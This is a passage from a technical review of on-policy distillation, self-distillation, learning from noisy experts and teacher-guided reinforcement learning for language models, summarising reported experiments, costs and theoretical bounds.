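Thinking Machines Lab quotes the Qwen team's own comparison. After offline distillation, a Qwen3 model scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while using on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours.

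In a similar experiment, the lab then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on teacher answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought the model to 60% on the same test. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The lab estimated that reaching 70% with more supervised fine-tuning would have taken about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The lower figure applies if the teacher's answers already exist, and the higher one includes the computation needed to generate them.

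The lab extrapolated that baseline from the trend up to 400,000 prompts instead of running it. The cost figures appear to cover only the training after the first 400,000 prompts. Including that first stage reduces the savings to a factor of about 3.5 to 4.4, because the demonstrations account for most of the total.

The comparison with reinforcement learning also leaves out the work of training the teacher. In another test, the lab trained a model by reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original model. Distillation reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. This is a fair estimate of the computation needed to copy a good policy, but the lab first had to find that policy with reinforcement learning.

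### Stronger teachers that don't help

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on math problems with each of two teachers. When the teacher was the student itself after reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The student didn't improve at all with the other teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that scored slightly higher on the tests.

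They also reversed the first experiment, using the model that had gone through reinforcement learning as the student and its earlier version as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to the same level when trained with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, even though that teacher scored higher than the student. The loss rewards agreement with the teacher on each token, so the student can lose a skill by imitating a teacher that solves the problems differently.

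Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher needs abilities that the student didn't acquire in its own training, and a compatible way of reasoning. They measure compatibility by the share of most likely next tokens that the two models have in common. This overlap rose from about 72% to 91% in the successful runs but stagnated in the failed run. Training only on the shared tokens worked nearly as well as training on all of the student's likeliest tokens. However, overlap isn't a fully reliable guide to results, since in one experiment prompts from the teacher's own training data gave better results but lower overlap. Those prompts also made the student's answers less varied, so Li and colleagues suggest mixing them with others.

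When the teacher and student reason too differently, it can help to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation, which is called a *cold start*. Li and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter teacher write 200,000 answers and fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter student on them. They then ran on-policy distillation on about 30,000 other prompts. This student did better throughout training than one that started on-policy distillation immediately, and its overlap with the teacher was higher and more stable.

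The cold start addresses missing coverage. A student that almost never begins an answer in the teacher's style gets almost no feedback on such answers. Supervised fine-tuning makes these answers more likely, and on-policy distillation can then refine them. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the order of the two stages, since the student with the cold start also received 200,000 more teacher answers and more computation.

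### Long answers and unreliable feedback

A teacher's feedback is less useful when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write. Li and colleagues measured this by cutting off long student answers at different points and letting the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Training worked best with answers limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable late in the run with limits of 10,000 and 15,000. At 15,000, the instability began at the end of the answers and spread toward the beginning.

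Fu, Huang and colleagues found a student model stuck repeating the same text. The teacher gave the repeated tokens high probabilities because a phrase that has occurred many times is likely to occur again, so the student received almost no penalty for a useless answer. Song and Zheng note that DAgger's guarantee may not hold in such cases, because a teacher model can predict the next token poorly when the preceding text is badly confused.

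Some failures have simpler causes. The student and teacher may split the same text into different tokens, or mark the end of an answer differently, and then the teacher penalizes text that it would accept in another form. In an experiment by Fu, Huang and colleagues, the student's average score on five math tests was 28.2 before training and the teacher's was 56.0:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
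| Feedback on the sampled token only | 36.4 |
| The same, ignoring mismatched special tokens | 40.7 |
| Feedback on several of the teacher's likeliest tokens | 41.7 |

Their new loss, in the last row, compares the two models on several tokens at each position, so it depends less on any single token. But ignoring the mismatched tokens gave most of the same benefit. Li and colleagues found that feedback on the sampled token did about as well as feedback on 4 to 64 tokens, so the new loss may help only with some pairs of models.

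### When the expert makes random mistakes

Teachers also make mistakes in familiar states. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study how random mistakes affect learning. In their model, the learner wants to match a clean expert $\pi_E$ but can observe only a noisy version:

$$\pi_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi_E(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

With probability $\eta$, the expert's action comes from a noise distribution $\nu$ instead. For text, this could be a typo or an arithmetic slip.

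At a noise level of 1%, a 1,000-token answer has no errors with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If one error can ruin the rest of an answer, nearly all demonstrations end in states that a noise-free expert would never visit, so they contain little information about what to do late in a correct answer.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that this can make learning from demonstrations impractical. For a deterministic clean expert, with $N$ noisy demonstrations and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the clean expert, the loss of the best version of cloning is at most of order

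$$R_{\max}\,(1-\eta)^{-T-2}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

This holds even though the learner knows the noise distribution and corrects for it. For 1,000 tokens and 1% noise, the factor $(1-\eta)^{-T-2}$ is about 24,000. It stays small as long as $\eta$ is below about $1/T$, or fewer than one error per demonstration on average. They also prove that no method using only demonstrations can avoid exponential growth with the horizon in the worst case.

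An interactive learner can write the text itself and ask the noisy expert for the next token at each point, so the expert's errors don't become part of the text. The learner can also combine many answers from similar states. If each answer is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 11 answers is wrong about 1% of the time.

For a deterministic clean expert and unknown noise, the algorithm of Sriraman and colleagues has an expected loss of at most order

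$$R_{\max}\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{(1-\alpha(1+\rho))^2\, m}$$

after $m$ rounds. Here $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the noise level, $\rho$ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any single token, and $\alpha(1+\rho)$ must be below 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.01$, noise increases the number of rounds needed by about 57%, however long the answers are. Each round includes an expert label for every token of one answer, so the number of labels still grows with length. If the clean expert is itself random, the guarantee is weaker, and the number of rounds grows with $T^2$.

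These theorems are compatible with those of Foster and colleagues, who proved that cloning is about as good as any interactive method when the expert is deterministic and the learner can represent it. Their learner tries to match the same expert who wrote the demonstrations. If $\eta$ is zero, the noisy and clean experts are the same and the exponential factor becomes 1. With noise, cloning still learns to imitate the noisy expert efficiently, but a small error relative to that expert can correspond to a large error relative to the clean one.

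Sriraman and colleagues tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with the student writing out intermediate results. Cloning learned fastest from a clean expert, but with 20% noise, their method reached perfect accuracy while cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions. Their method differs from standard on-policy distillation mainly in always choosing the student's most likely token when generating text, which keeps the student's own random errors out of the text. This matters a great deal in their test because the noisy expert gives only random tokens once the text contains an error, which is harsher than constant noise and favors methods that avoid errors.

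Sriraman and colleagues also trained a 270-million-parameter student on grade-school math problems with a 1-billion-parameter teacher. Even with the teacher in its normal setting, every on-policy method did far better than cloning. This is consistent with the theorems that favor cloning, since a small student probably can't represent the teacher. They then made the teacher so random that it solved no problems, and only one version of their method still learned.

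The theory assumes random noise that an average can remove, so it doesn't cover a teacher that makes the same mistake every time.

### A model as its own teacher

Often, demonstrations are available but a larger teacher model is not. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model as both teacher and student. To create the teacher, they show the model a demonstration $c$ along with the question $x$ and prompt it to answer in its own words. The student sees only the question and writes an answer, and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's. This lets a fixed set of demonstrations provide feedback on new rollouts.

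The method also has an interpretation as inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy maximizes a reward $r$ minus a penalty $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_k$. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_k(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, the same form as in relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)\big] + C(x),$$

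where $C(x)$ doesn't depend on the answer. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with the demonstration in its prompt is close to the best policy $\pi^*$. Each token's reward is then how much more likely the demonstration makes it, on a logarithmic scale.

They checked this assumption on a task that requires calling the right software tool. The model succeeded on 42% of the examples without demonstrations and on 100% with them. The prompt contained a correct answer, so the perfect score is not surprising, but the reasoning was also valid in all 50 cases they inspected. The teacher stayed closer to the original model than a fine-tuned model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

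In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that required the new facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. The model also kept more of its other abilities after self-distillation than after supervised fine-tuning.

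The difference was largest when the demonstrations contained only short answers. On medical questions, supervised fine-tuning reduced a reasoning model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7%. The fine-tuned model had learned from the demonstrations to write much shorter reasoning, so this comparison shows a problem with the data as well as with off-policy training.

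Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, which couldn't make good use of the demonstration in its prompt. It did better by four points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model. The student also sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." although it had seen no text.

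*iSDFT* (2026) introduces a variant that limits how far the student moves toward the teacher, and describes the original method as an extreme case that accepts the teacher's probabilities completely. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning when a model learns a single task. This suggests that self-distillation mainly improves what the model remembers afterward, although Shenfeld and colleagues also measured higher scores on the new tasks.

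*Towards On-Policy SFT* instead changes the demonstrations. It rewrites the training texts to resemble what the model itself would write, then uses a modified form of supervised fine-tuning. It reports that this method generalizes about as well as leading offline reinforcement learning methods and is as efficient as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Is it the states or the feedback?

Supervised fine-tuning gives one correct token per position, while a teacher can give probabilities for every possible token. A student that learns from a teacher's probabilities may therefore do better even if its own rollouts contribute nothing. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and changed only the source of the text. On the tool task, students trained offline on the teacher's answers, with or without its probabilities, did better than students trained with ordinary fine-tuning but worse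 than the student that learned on its own rollouts. This is good evidence that it matters which states the student trains on, although it comes from one task and on-policy training also uses more computation.

Nie's evidence is weaker. He deliberately overtrained a 0.6-billion-parameter model and then used it as a teacher for on-policy distillation:

| Model | Grade-school math | Truthfulness | General knowledge |
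|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.8% | 30.0% | 43.6% |
| Overtrained teacher | 42.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Student of that teacher | 46.6% | 27.5% | 43.0% |
| Moderate supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 29.5% | 44.4% |

The student beat its teacher on all three tests, which Nie attributes to learning from its own states. But on two of the tests, its scores lie between those of the original model and the teacher, as they would if the student had moved only part of the way toward the teacher. Moderate supervised fine-tuning did better than this student on all three tests, so off-policy training isn't always harmful.

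In Nie's experiments, too, visiting the right states wasn't enough. The student's math score fell to 4.0% when the teacher gave probabilities for only the next token. Training succeeded when the teacher instead wrote a short continuation of the student's text, which showed the student how to proceed.

### Learning a reward from fine-tuning data

Demonstrations can also teach a model which of two answers is better, if the model's own output serves as the worse one. *Self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues published in 2024, works this way. Song and Zheng describe the model as improving without a teacher by learning to distinguish its own text from human text.

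The reward formula from self-distillation shows how this works. Let $y$ be a human answer and $y'$ an answer to the same prompt from the previous version of the model, $\pi_k$. Putting the formula into the two-option rule for human preferences gives the probability that $y$ is the better answer:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_k(y' \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

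The constant $C(x)$ cancels because both answers have the same prompt, so the learner doesn't have to estimate a partition function. Before the update, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_k$, so the probability is 50%. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the log-probability of the human answer by 5 and lowering that of the model's answer by 5 increases the probability to 73%. The model then generates new answers, and the process repeats.

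Supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the human answers. Comparing those answers with the model's current outputs also lowers the probability of the outputs, which play the same role as background samples in reward learning. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) also learns a reward from human demonstrations and reports better results than supervised fine-tuning alone.

As with SQIL's fixed labels, the model's answer is labeled worse than the teacher's even when it is good, which matters more as the model improves. A model can also learn to tell the two kinds of answer apart by length or formatting.

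### Teacher solutions inside reinforcement learning

If a program can check the answers, a model can learn from its own attempts without a teacher. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. But if every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will all be wrong about 92% of the time.

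*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) adds solutions from a stronger teacher model to these groups. Suppose a group contains seven wrong answers from the student and one correct teacher solution. The average reward is 1/8, so the teacher's solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each student answer gets −0.125. If six of the student's seven answers are right, the teacher's advantage falls to 0.125, and if all seven are right, it is zero. The teacher's solution therefore has less influence as the student gets better at solving a problem.

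The teacher's solution comes from a different policy, so an unbiased update would need an importance weight. If the teacher gives an important token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.01, the weight for that token is 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. The student then learns almost nothing from the step it was missing. Leaving out the weight fixes this but makes the update close to supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solution. The 2025 method compromises by giving more weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability.

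Agarwal and colleagues combine a teacher and a reward without using the teacher's texts. The student writes all the answers and maximizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of agreeing with the teacher. They used this to reduce false statements in summaries while also improving their quality. It requires no importance weights for teacher texts, and the teacher gives feedback even when every answer is wrong. But it can't show the student a solution that the student would never begin to write. For such problems, the student needs teacher solutions, either in the groups or in a cold start beforehand.
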